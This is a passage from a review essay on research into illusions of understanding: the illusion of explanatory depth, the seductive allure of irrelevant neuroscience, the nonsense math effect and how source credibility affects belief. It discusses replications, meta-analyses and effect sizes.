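| Second (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Third (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

After trying to explain how a zipper works, people also gave lower ratings of how well they understood snow. In every experiment, ratings fell at least as much for the items people had not explained as for the one they had. Meyers and colleagues caution against concluding that explaining a different item lowers ratings more, since the results varied from item to item. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers rated their understanding of them higher afterwards, but lowered their ratings for everything else.

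People in the copying group, who explained nothing, also gave lower ratings the second time, perhaps because being asked again made them think their first answer was too high. This alone could account for about half of the fall in the second experiment. In the third, explaining an item lowered its rating by only 0.06 points more than copying did, a difference well within the range of chance. Studies without a copying group will therefore tend to exaggerate the effect of explaining. More people also seem to have dropped out of the explaining groups than the copying groups, and those who stayed may have been more reflective.

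Wilson and Marsh found an even clearer drop in ratings for items people had not explained. Their students rated their understanding of twelve household devices and explained six of them. Average ratings fell from 4.12 to 3.40, and fell further for the devices they had not explained. However, the students re-rated those devices last, after struggling through all six explanations, so they may have become more discouraged as the session went on.

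These results make it hard to treat a fall in rated understanding as the discovery of a particular gap. A meteorologist who failed to explain a zipper might lower her rating for snow, even though she understands snow well. The Waterloo dissertation keeps part of the original account by proposing that when people fail to explain something, they temporarily notice gaps in their knowledge of it and also feel less knowledgeable about most other things. As evidence for this, ratings fell more when people's explanations were worse than their initial ratings implied, but only for the items they had explained. Wilson and Marsh also found that the quality of an explanation predicted the fall for the explained device but not for the others.

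In a second experiment that Wilson reports, the illusion at least partly returned when students repeated the task after a week. They overrated their understanding both of devices they had explained before and of new ones, and explaining lowered their ratings again.

### Political opinions

A claim about politics made the illusion well known outside psychology. In 2013, Philip Fernbach, Sloman and two colleagues proposed that people hold extreme views partly because they think they understand policies better than they do. According to their summary, quoted in Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, people who explained in detail how a policy would work rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. People who listed reasons for their preference did neither. In another experiment, explaining a policy reduced donations to advocacy groups.

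Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated these experiments in three preregistered studies published in 2021. Rated understanding fell again after people explained the policies, but their positions did not become more moderate. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* classes their work and a larger 2023 study by Walker and colleagues as failed replications. Walker and colleagues found that positions were more extreme when people set out their understanding of a policy. Their paper's title refers to "puncturing the knowledge illusion", which implies that rated understanding fell, but FORRT records only the result for opinions.

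Sloman and Marc-Lluís Vives responded in 2022 that the effect on opinions depends on the kind of issue. Someone who supports a policy for its expected consequences has a reason to be less sure when she finds she can't explain how it would produce them. The mechanism hardly matters if she supports the policy because of a sacred value, one she refuses to trade off against other things. For example, a person who opposes assisted suicide because he thinks killing is always wrong doesn't need to know how a law permitting it would be administered.

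This would explain why opinions move on some issues and not on others. It explains less well why close replications failed, since these keep the original materials as far as possible. The policies would have to have become more tied to sacred values since the original study, which is possible in American politics but needs separate evidence. Opinions might also not change for the simpler reason that many people support a policy because they trust a party or an expert who supports it, and never thought their own grasp of the details justified their view.

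Feeling ignorant may instead make people more willing to defer. In a 2020 study, Meyers and colleagues had people try to explain an economic issue and then told them what most economists, or most members of the public, thought about it. Those who had tried to explain something moved further toward the economists' view than toward the public's, even when they had explained something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off. This deference helps when the experts are right, but it could also make people easier to persuade with a bad argument that has expert backing.

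### Whether overrated understanding leads people to accept bad explanations

A reader who overrates her understanding of vaccines might accept a faulty explanation of them without checking, because it seems to match what she already knows. Or she might trust her own view and dismiss the explanation regardless of its quality. Wilson cites evidence that people who think they understand a subject may decline expert advice. We therefore can't predict from the illusion whether a reader will accept or reject someone else's reasoning.

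In the best-known study of internet searching, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil found in 2015 that people who had just looked up explanations online thought themselves better able to answer questions on unrelated subjects than people who had not searched. The searchers seem to have mistaken access to knowledge for knowledge in their heads. But the researchers did not ask people to judge good and bad explanations, so the study can't show whether searching makes people accept more bad ones.

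One set of experiments suggests that answers from AI systems do not inflate self-rated understanding further. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun reported in 2025 that people who learned about a topic from an AI-written summary considered their knowledge shallower than did people who used ordinary web links. The summary readers also gave others sparser advice on the topic. They seem to have noticed that they had learned less, at least in comparison with the other group. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a 2026 essay, predicts instead that illusions of understanding will increase as outside information becomes easier to get.

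There is better evidence that a bad explanation can create a false sense of understanding in the first place. Liquin and Lombrozo's work suggested that feeling satisfied with an answer is a poor sign of having learned from it. Irrelevant neuroscience may also inflate people's sense of understanding. Cruz and Lombrozo asked 421 people to read explanations, write their own, and predict how good others would find them. Those who had read an explanation with jargon but left the jargon out of their own were especially bad at predicting this. Perhaps they had only the impression that an explanation existed, and mistook this for having understood one.

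Cruz and Lombrozo link the illusion more directly to flawed explanations. In their account, readers who don't know a technical term assume that it covers a missing step. One of their examples is the claim that scented candles can lead to bladder cancer because burning them changes "base excision repair mechanisms". The claim leaves out how those changes lead to cancer. In their experiments, jargon made circular explanations seem to have fewer gaps, and this statistically accounted for part of the rise in satisfaction. Even invented terms such as "dryholysis", which nobody could have understood, made people more satisfied with circular explanations.

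### Whether explaining exposes the flaw

If readers accept a circular explanation because they assume that jargon fills the gap, making them look for the missing step should help. Cruz and Lombrozo tried two ways of doing this. In one study, 1,026 people read either circular or complete explanations, rated them, and then tried to answer a follow-up question that only the complete explanations answered. After the question, jargon did less to make circular explanations satisfying, and this change was associated with people seeing more gaps. Satisfaction with complete explanations showed no comparable change, so the question did not just make people more critical of everything.

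In the other study, 512 people rated two circular explanations, one with jargon and one without, then wrote their own explanation of each phenomenon and rated the originals again. Satisfaction with the jargon version fell by 0.42 points, and ratings of how many gaps it had rose by 0.54. Rating the explanations twice is unlikely to have caused these changes by itself, because satisfaction with the plain version rose by 0.13.

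People liked the plain explanation slightly more after trying to write their own, even though it was just as circular as before. This small rise is a reason to be cautious about explaining as a general remedy. Some people may have discovered how hard the question was and judged the original more kindly. Others may have thought of a plausible mechanism and credited the text with it. Explaining reduced the advantage that jargon gave to a bad explanation, but it did not make people harsher toward bad explanations in general.

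A reader can repeat the sentence about scented candles perfectly, technical term included, without noticing that anything is missing. She is more likely to notice if she has to explain in her own words how the changes lead to cancer. But the experiments on unrelated items suggest that a reader who struggles to explain this may lose confidence in her understanding generally, and blame her own ignorance for a gap in the text.

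Cruz and Lombrozo's bad explanations left steps out, and a reader can notice a missing step when she tries to supply it. A complete explanation with one false step should be harder to catch this way. Suppose she reads that summer is warm because the Earth is then closer to the sun, and that things get hotter when they are closer to a source of heat. She can easily restate this false explanation, and may feel more confident in it afterwards. She would do better to ask what else would follow if it were true. The whole planet would have summer at the same time, but Australia has winter when Europe has summer.

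## Irrelevant neuroscience in explanations

People rate explanations of thought and behaviour higher when they contain neuroscience, even if the neuroscience explains nothing. Psychologists call this the seductive allure effect. It seems similar to Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that technical terms can make a circular explanation more satisfying because readers assume the terms fill in a missing step.

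### The original experiments

In 2008, Deena Weisberg, Frank Keil and three colleagues asked people to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know it when only half do.

*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reprints the explanations of this finding with slight edits. The good explanation is that people have "trouble switching their point of view" and so project their knowledge onto others. The circular one, that "subjects make more mistakes when they have to judge the knowledge of others", only restates the finding. Two further versions add to these explanations that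 brain scans link the curse to a frontal lobe circuit involved in self-knowledge.

Knowing where in the brain a judgment takes place doesn't explain why it goes wrong. According to *People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, the neuroscience in these materials was irrelevant mainly because it restated in brain terms what readers already knew from the description of the finding.

Weisberg's team tested 81 people without neuroscience training, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class, and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups rated good explanations above circular ones on a scale from −3 to +3. Väth and colleagues give the original averages as 0.88 for good explanations and −0.28 for circular ones. Adding neuroscience raised laypeople's and students' ratings of circular explanations. It did not raise experts' ratings of circular explanations, and it lowered their ratings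 of good ones. The experts' reaction is the best evidence that the added neuroscience had no explanatory value.

### Whether readers respond to the neuroscience itself

In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues set out to fix two weaknesses in the 2008 materials. Explanations with neuroscience were longer, and the addition also changed the grammar. In the plain circular version, the restatement comes right after "because", so the circularity is easy to see. In the neuroscience version, "because" is followed by a mention of the frontal lobes, and the restatement comes in a separate sentence. This change in grammar alone might have made readers miss the circularity.

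Fernandez-Duque and colleagues left the explanation intact and added the irrelevant neuroscience as a separate sentence at the end. In their first experiment, this sentence raised students' ratings by 0.88 points on a seven-point scale, while good explanations scored 0.70 points higher than circular ones. The added sentence therefore affected ratings at least as much as the quality of the explanation did.

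The next three experiments compared neuroscience with other irrelevant additions. For the curse of knowledge, the social science addition was the claim that self-knowledge develops jointly in people raised in interdependent societies, and the natural science addition linked self-knowledge to changes in the structure of DNA. The table gives the advantage of neuroscience over each alternative, in points.

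| Experiment | Students | Over no addition | Over social science | Over natural science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91 | 0.88 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Second | 90 | 0.48 | 0.31 | Not tested |
| Third | 96 | Not tested | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 108 | Not tested | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Length can account for only part of the effect, since neuroscience did better than additions of similar length. Prestige doesn't explain it well either. The students admired the natural sciences far more than the social sciences, yet natural science additions beat social science ones by only 0.20 points in the third experiment and scored slightly lower in the fourth. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues think people give neuroscience a special role in explaining the mind because they see the brain as the mind's engine.

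A simpler possibility is that a sentence about the frontal lobes seems more relevant to a psychological finding than a sentence about DNA. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had other students rate the added sentences separately from the explanations, and these students rated the natural science sentences at least as highly as the neuroscience ones. But the researchers accept that a sentence can seem good by itself and still look out of place in an explanation. Readers are often right to expect facts about the brain to bear on psychology, but here they mistakenly give credit for a fact that doesn't help explain the finding.

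In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) matched length both by padding the plain explanations and by shortening the neuroscience versions, because irrelevant padding might make a plain explanation worse. Each of their 381 participants saw either only explanations with neuroscience or only explanations without it. Neuroscience and extra length independently raised ratings, by 0.23 and 0.22 points respectively. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than circular ones, a difference about three times as large as the effect of neuroscience.

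A second experiment by the same researchers shows how this can change a reader's choice. They gave 260 people a good explanation and a circular one for the same finding and asked which was more satisfying, with "both are equal" as a third option.

| Which explanations contained neuroscience | Good explanation chosen |
|---|---|
| Both | 72.0% |
| Neither | 63.5% |
| Only the circular one | 51.7% |

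People chose the good explanation most often when both explanations contained neuroscience, so reading about the brain did not stop them from comparing explanations. Neuroscience led them to choose worse when only the circular explanation contained it. Most of this effect came from the undergraduates. Among the online workers, the difference between having neuroscience in neither explanation and having it only in the circular one could easily have been due to chance.

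The participants also had to justify their choices. In the conditions with neuroscience, 58% of the justifications mentioned the brain or used one of the neuroscience terms, and 84% of those treated it as a strength of the explanation. One participant wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Others saw the problem, including an undergraduate who objected that naming frontal lobe areas only identifies where the processing occurs.

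Weisberg and colleagues then tested whether the technical vocabulary was responsible. They replaced terms such as "parietal lobe" with plain references to brain scans and brain areas, and compared the two versions in a new group of 170 people. Both versions averaged about 0.29, compared with −0.03 for explanations without neuroscience, so the effect apparently doesn't depend on jargon. The −0.03 average came from participants in the first experiment, so it is a weaker comparison than one between randomly assigned groups.

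Researchers disagree about whether irrelevant neuroscience helps bad explanations more than good ones. In a 2008 study, it raised laypeople's ratings of circular explanations but not of good ones, which would make the two harder to tell apart. In all four experiments by Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, it raised ratings of both equally. If that pattern is right, readers who see neuroscience rate explanations higher but distinguish good ones from circular ones just as well. Adding neuroscience to a circular explanation would still raise its rating, and this would help it most when readers compare it with a good explanation that doesn't mention the brain.

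### Explanations from a more basic science

Perhaps readers like any explanation that refers to smaller parts or more fundamental processes. Philosophers call such explanations reductive, and many of the best explanations in science take this form. A reader who has learned to expect this form might be satisfied by it even when it explains nothing.

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, tested this with 259 people and findings from six fields, which they ranked from social science down through psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry to physics. Half the participants read explanations that stayed within the finding's field. The others read explanations with an irrelevant reference to the next field down or, for physics findings, to smaller particles or more basic forces.

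One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads faster when another male is nearby. The good explanation was that the lizards are defending their territory and that bobbing is a sign of aggression. The bad one was that males notice other males and bob their heads more, as they commonly do in the mating season. The reductive versions added that aggressive behaviour goes with high levels of testosterone, which doesn't explain why lizards express aggression by bobbing their heads.

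Participants rated reductive explanations 1.26 on average and the others 1.04, on a scale from −3 to 3. When Hopkins and colleagues analysed the fields separately, the effect was clear only for psychology. It was weaker but in the same direction for physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. For social science it reversed, with explanations that referred to psychology scoring 0.90 and those that did not scoring 1.13. Participants held psychology in higher regard than the social sciences, so this result is also evidence against a simple preference for prestigious fields.

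Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does reductive information increase satisfaction*, could not reproduce the general preference for reductive explanations in three preregistered online experiments, some of which used the original materials. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers thought and may be changing over time. In an earlier conference report on three preregistered tests, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes*, Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues (2023) also found no difference between political and non-political topics, or between conservative and liberal participants. There is better evidence that people are impressed by neuroscience in psychology than that they are impressed by chemistry in biology, so the general preference is a doubtful explanation for the neuroscience effect.

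### Brain images

Much of the early worry about neuroscience concerned coloured pictures of the brain, and it rested largely on three experiments in McCabe and Castel's *Seeing is believing* (2008). In the first, 156 students read short news articles about invented studies, each of which drew a conclusion that its evidence didn't support. One article concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability, because television and arithmetic both activated the temporal lobe. Students agreed slightly more that the scientific reasoning made sense when the article came with a brain image than with a bar graph or no picture (effect size 0.26).

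The bar graph was not quite a fair comparison because it showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe, while the brain images also showed that the active areas had similar shapes and positions. This similarity is extra evidence that television and arithmetic use the same part of the brain, but not that one improves the other.

In the second experiment, 128 students rated articles higher with a brain image than with a coloured map of brain activity that looked less like a brain. The effect size was 0.20, and the result was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The third experiment used a real BBC article about lie detection, without planted errors. Its 108 participants agreed more strongly that brain imaging can be used as a lie detector when the article included a brain image, with an effect size of 0.40.

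Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, wanted to build on this work but had trouble reproducing the basic result. They ran ten replications of the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, with 1,971 people in total. When they pooled their results with the original data, the image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (margin of error 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original experiment.

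Michael and colleagues considered whether people had become warier of neuroscience since the original study. To check, they also repeated the 2008 experiment on written explanations, using only circular ones, with 797 people across five experiments. Across the new experiments and the original combined, neuroscience raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error from 0.23 to 0.57. As a share of the scale, this was nearly three times the effect of the image. Any increase in wariness had not eliminated the effect of the text.

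These results don't establish that words persuade people better than pictures in general. The BBC article was already about neuroscience, so the image had little to add, and participants rated their agreement with a claim, not their satisfaction with an explanation. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues made a closer comparison in their first experiment, which presented explanations of psychological findings with no neuroscience, with a neuroscience sentence, or with that sentence and a brain image. Adding the image to the sentence raised ratings by only 0.05 points. Few studies have tested a brain image without neuroscience in the text.

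### Satisfaction, felt understanding and agreement

Väth and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin that combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 observations, and included only people without a degree in a relevant field. Adding neuroscience had an average effect of g = 0.25, with a margin of error from 0.18 to 0.31. At that size, about 60% of people who saw the neuroscience would rate the explanation above the average rating from those who did not.

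Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect (−0.22) to a fairly large positive one (0.72). Bennett and McLaughlin identified eight outlying experiments. Without them, the average effect fell to 0.20 and the plausible range for a new study narrowed to between 0 and 0.40. The averages below also exclude those eight.

| Type of study | Average effect (g) |
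|---|---|
| Each person judged material with and without neuroscience | 0.28 |
| Each person judged only one kind | 0.18 |
| One kind only: satisfaction, quality or felt understanding | 0.28 |
| One kind only: convincingness or agreement | 0.09 |

Bennett and McLaughlin had predicted the difference between designs. They describe an experiment, published by Schweitzer and colleagues in 2013, in which a brain image had an effect of 0.5 when people saw it after a version without one, and no effect (−0.02) when they saw it first. People may need a plain version for comparison before the neuroscience seems to add anything. The between-person figure of 0.18 therefore probably better estimates the effect in ordinary reading.

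The split between satisfaction and agreement is more interesting but less secure, because Bennett and McLaughlin thought of it only after looking at the data. It is also hard to separate from the difference between text and pictures. Of the 18 experiments in the agreement group, 11 were the lie-detection experiment and its ten replications, all of which tested a brain image. The other seven had effects between −0.08 and 0.12, which fits the idea that neuroscience rarely changes agreement, but some of these also used images. The grouping is also debatable, because Bennett and McLaughlin counted agreement that "the scientific reasoning in the article made sense" as a measure of being convinced, though it could just as well be a rating of quality.

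In *Explaining the alluring influence of neuroscience information on scientific reasoning*, Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) had people evaluate flawed scientific studies with or without irrelevant neuroscience, and measured several outcomes in the same people. Participants who read the neuroscience were much more inclined to think they understood the mechanism behind the behaviour, with an effect size of 0.94. The neuroscience raised their ratings of the article's quality by less. It did not make the article more convincing to them or affect how well they found the flaw in the study.

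Readers detected the flaw about as well with the neuroscience as without it, which suggests that the neuroscience did not work by distracting them from the flaw. Rhodes and colleagues found that it increased readers' sense of understanding, with no sign that they examined the study less well, and described this as an illusion of explanatory depth. Ikeda and colleagues reported a similar result in 2013. A brain picture made people think they had understood a scientific text better, more so than a bar graph did, but did not improve their scores on objective measures of understanding.

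Neuroscience may affect agreement more when readers already lean towards the conclusion. In Scurich and Shniderman's *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (2014), people found neuroscientific evidence persuasive only when it supported what they already believed. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins point out that the study had no condition without neuroscience. The same people might therefore have preferred any evidence that supported their view, as readers of political arguments do.

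Bennett and McLaughlin analysed courtroom studies separately and found mixed results. Evidence of a brain abnormality may make mock jurors see a defendant as less to blame but also more likely to reoffend, so their verdicts are a poor measure of whether they found an explanation satisfying.

The overall average may also be too high. More small studies found large effects than found none, which often indicates publication bias. Bennett and McLaughlin knew of four unpublished studies, only one of which had found a significant effect. They calculated that 5,270 null results would make the average statistically non-significant. This suggests that the true effect is unlikely to be zero, but doesn't show how far below the average it might be. However, seven of the eleven smallest experiments measured quality or satisfaction. If neuroscience affects those outcomes more, the choice of outcomes may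 explain part of the apparent publication bias.

The average could understate the effect for bad explanations, though, because Bennett and McLaughlin combined the results for good and circular explanations when a study had tested both. If neuroscience mainly helps circular explanations, as in the 2008 study, averaging would hide some of that effect.

### What expertise protects against

The preregistered study by Väth and colleagues directly tested whether expertise changes the effect. They planned to recruit 1,000 people but ended with 430, who each rated up to four explanations in German or English. The explanations covered the same 18 findings as the 2008 study, with the neuroscience in a separate sentence. People at every level of expertise preferred good explanations to circular ones, while adding neuroscience raised ratings mostly among less expert readers.

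The table gives a rough comparison based on the coefficients that Väth and colleagues published. A figure of 2 means that adding neuroscience doubles the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale, and a figure below 1 means that it lowers those odds.

| Highest level of expertise | People | Change in odds from adding neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
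| University degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

Replacing a circular explanation with a good one also multiplied the odds by about 2, so for readers with a high school diploma, irrelevant neuroscience raised the odds about as much as a good explanation did. The model assumes that the effect changes steadily from one education level to the next, so the figures come from a fitted trend, not from separate measurements of each group.

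Expertise did not clearly help people tell good explanations from circular ones. Good explanations received an average rating of 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, a gap that Väth and colleagues found surprisingly small, and some experts rated circular explanations a 2 or a 3. The study had fewer participants than planned and could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor's *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) provides some evidence of one. It tested 580 people with graduate training in six scientific fields or philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, the experts in that study rated good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, a much wider gap.

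Results also depended heavily on which finding people read about. In the online study, ratings differed between the 18 findings by about as much as between good and circular explanations. Väth and colleagues had also used one finding, the curse of knowledge, as a classroom exercise with 887 biology and biochemistry students between 2008 and 2022. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's score from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2, while the circular explanation scored close to zero with or without it. Individual classes varied so much that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students, so a study with a few dozen participants and a handful of items could easily mislead.

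Expertise seems to protect people only within their own field. Neuroscientists in the 2008 study were not taken in by irrelevant neuroscience, and specialists in personnel selection have resisted it when judging a personality test. But Bennett and McLaughlin report that scientists from other fields were susceptible in the 2019 study. A chemist, for example, may not know enough about the frontal lobes to see that mentioning them explains nothing.

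A little training in neuroscience doesn't protect people from this effect, and may make them more susceptible to it. Weisberg and colleagues note that in the 2008 study, the 22 students taking a neuroscience class were more attracted to irrelevant neuroscience than the untrained participants were. In their later choice experiment, undergraduates were twice as likely as online workers to cite the brain as a reason for preferring an explanation. Weisberg and colleagues suggest that students learning what the brain does may be more inclined to see it as a cause.

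General reasoning skill doesn't seem to protect people from this effect either. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues gave students the Cognitive Reflection Test and sets of syllogisms. In three of the four experiments, students who did better on at least one of these tests were also somewhat better at telling good explanations from circular ones. But they showed almost no sign of being less impressed by the irrelevant neuroscience.

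## Irrelevant mathematics and technical obscurity

Few readers outside a technical field can check its equations, just as few can check a claim about the frontal lobes. If irrelevant neuroscience makes an explanation seem better, a meaningless equation might do the same for a piece of research. That effect would be hard to reconcile with the idea that people treat ease of understanding as a sign of truth, since they should then find text they can't follow less believable.

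### A meaningless equation

In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) tested whether mathematics impresses people who can't follow it. Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics to social science and suspected that some social scientists included equations to make their papers look impressive.

The participants were 200 American adults from an online labour market, who each earned 50 cents for about five minutes' work. All had a postgraduate degree, usually a master's, and some experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two real papers and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among the Meriam, who fish and hunt turtles in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects the chances of black and white job seekers.

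Half of the participants saw the first abstract with an extra sentence at the end, and the other half saw the second abstract with the same sentence. It announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects":

TPP = T0 − fT0df² − fTPdf

Eriksson had adapted it from a study of reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything that the symbols could stand for.

On average, people rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it, an effect size of about 0.22. If the equation made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur about four times in a thousand. The margins of error in the table are calculated from Eriksson's averages and standard deviations.

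| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |
| All | 200 | 4.7 | 1.8 to 7.6 |

Differences this large between fields would also arise by chance only about six times in a thousand, but the figures for single fields are imprecise. Eriksson's abstract lists medicine among the fields that showed no effect, though 16 people from medicine are too few to establish that. The 31 people in the "other" category account for almost half of the overall effect.

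Experience reading research did not seem to help. The equation impressed people who had read more than 100 reports at least as much as those who had read between 10 and 100. Mathematical training is the obvious explanation for the difference between fields, but Eriksson did not measure mathematical skill and accepts that other differences between the groups could be responsible.

No one appears to have published a replication. The statistical evidence is reasonably strong for a single study, but it comes from one equation and two abstracts, and a replication would probably show a smaller effect.

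The experiment also didn't test an irrelevant sentence without mathematics, so the extra length might have raised the ratings. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) reports an experiment in which evaluators gave original reviews of scientific papers an average score of 3.73 and reviews padded with useless text an average of 4.29. But length alone doesn't easily explain why science graduates didn't rate the longer abstract higher, unless they noticed that the equation was out of place and lowered their ratings by about as much as the length had raised them.

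Some participants may have had a better reason for their ratings. A commenter on *Prestigious nonsense, tendentious frames*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, pointed out that abstracts in some fields promise a surprising result and leave the details to the paper. A reader could think that successfully applying such a model to food sharing would be impressive. That makes the higher rating more understandable, but a careful reader would still have wondered what reaction times or "sequential effects" had to do with turtle hunting.

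Unjustified mathematics also appears in published research. *The complex dynamics of wishful thinking* (2013) criticised psychologists' use of differential equations to support a "critical positivity ratio", a supposed tipping point in the balance between positive and negative emotions. It argued that researchers need theoretical or empirical grounds for applying such equations to a social phenomenon. The case shows that faulty mathematics can pass peer review, but it does not show that the mathematics persuaded the reviewers.

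### Graphs and formulas in advertising

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink made a similar claim about advertising in 2014. In one experiment, people read about a medicine, and some also saw a graph that added no information. According to Newswise's *Blinded by non-science*, 96.6% of those who saw the graph believed the medicine worked, compared with 67.7% of those who did not.

Another experiment had 57 participants, according to GBH's *Just seeing charts and graphs makes drug claims more credible* (2014). Half saw the drug's chemical formula. They expected the drug to work for 5.9 hours on average, while the others expected 3.8, according to FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science* (2014). Media reports often mention this study alongside claims about mathematics, but a chemical formula shows what a substance is made of and involves no calculation.

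The graph result has not replicated well. FORRT's *Blinded with science* lists one replication paper, by Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen in 2018, and classes it as a failed replication. Across four experiments, they found that text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone. They did not retest the formula, so the evidence for that finding still comes only from the original 57 people.

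Wansink's later record is another reason for caution. In 2018, Cornell University concluded that he had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data and using problematic statistical techniques. Wansink denied fraud. Journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. Without a successful replication, his experiments with Tal deserve very little weight, although this record doesn't prove that they were faulty.

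Technical words may add more to an advertisement's persuasiveness than a graph does. *Looks like science, must be true* (2015), Tal and Wansink's article in the jury research magazine The Jury Expert, describes a 2004 study by Haard, Slater and Long on unproven supplements such as shark cartilage. People found the product descriptions more convincing, and the products more beneficial, when the text contained terms they could not understand, such as "angiogenesis inhibitor". These terms at least seem to explain how the product works, much as jargon seems to fill the gap in a circular explanation.

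### Whether equations put readers off

Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, found that papers with more equations were cited less often, although we might expect the reverse if mathematics impresses readers. They counted the equations in all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998, and the citations each paper had received from other researchers by 2011.

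Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. Two more per page would leave a paper with about 52% of the citations (0.72 × 0.72), but that is a large increase, since the average was only 0.43 equations per page, including those in appendices. For citations from nontheoretical papers, the drop per additional equation was 35%. Long papers with many equations did somewhat better among theorists.

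These figures show an association, and equations may not be what put readers off. Gibbons (2012), in *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, argues that biologists may be less interested in theory, which usually comes with equations. In a reanalysis that let the effect vary by journal, he found that citations rose with the density of equations in *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory than the journal he compared it with.

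Fawcett and Higginson's result for equations in appendices is too imprecise to answer Gibbons. It is relevant because a paper with its equations in an appendix is just as theoretical but easier to read. They found no drop in citations for these equations, but the margin of error runs from 35% fewer citations per additional equation per page to 52% more, which includes the 28% drop they found for the main text.

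The evidence from physics is weaker still. In *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'*, Higginson and Fawcett (2016) found that papers in *Physical Review Letters* had 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2016), who had collected the data, argued in *Reply to comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* that citation counts are too noisy to support such a conclusion.

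Even if equations do reduce citations, Eriksson's result could still be right. A biologist might admire a mathematical paper and never cite it because she can't use it in her own work. Eriksson's participants also read only one equation, and they didn't need to understand it to give a rating. Mathematics may therefore help a writer impress people who read it briefly, even if it would make them give up on a whole article.

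### The same nonsense from a scientist and a guru

Experimenters can separate the effect of trust in a source from the effect of the text itself by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Eriksson changed the text, while Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, changed the supposed author.

Researchers showed 10,195 people in 24 countries two meaningless statements, one attributed to a scientist and the other to a spiritual guru. They produced the statements with a website that strings New Age buzzwords together, according to Scimex's *'Pseudo-profound bullsh\*t' seems more credible*. Each statement came with a name and a photograph, set against a chalkboard for the scientist and stars for the guru.

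In every country, people on average found the scientist's nonsense more credible than the guru's. The overall difference was 0.70 points on a seven-point scale (uncertainty range 0.60 to 0.79). It was 0.83 points when Hoogeveen and colleagues used only the first statement each person read, so it did not depend on people comparing the two. They had predicted no overall difference, because they expected religious people to favour the guru and others to favour the scientist.

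Each standard deviation of religious belief reduced the scientist's advantage by about 0.21 points, so someone one standard deviation more religious than average would still favour the scientist by about half a point.

Seventy-six percent of people rated the scientist's statement at or above the middle of the credibility scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. These figures may overstate how gullible people were, because the typical answer was the midpoint itself, which many may have chosen because they couldn't tell. They also had nothing to gain by being accurate.

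Every statement had a named source, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the scientist and how much from the guru. The researchers cite other work in which nonsense seemed more profound when attributed to a famous name, such as Aristotle or the Dalai Lama, than when no author was given. The photographs and backgrounds may also have mattered, since a man in front of a chalkboard looks knowledgeable.

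Sources can influence even judgments of logic, where they should be irrelevant. *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations* describes an experiment in which people were more likely to accept the conclusions of syllogisms when the syllogisms came from a Harvard psychologist than from a mechanic. It says this result needs replication. In the paper's own experiment, people judged explanations of mechanical phenomena most accurately when they thought scientists had written them, so the effect was not just greater leniency.

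### Sentences that sound profound

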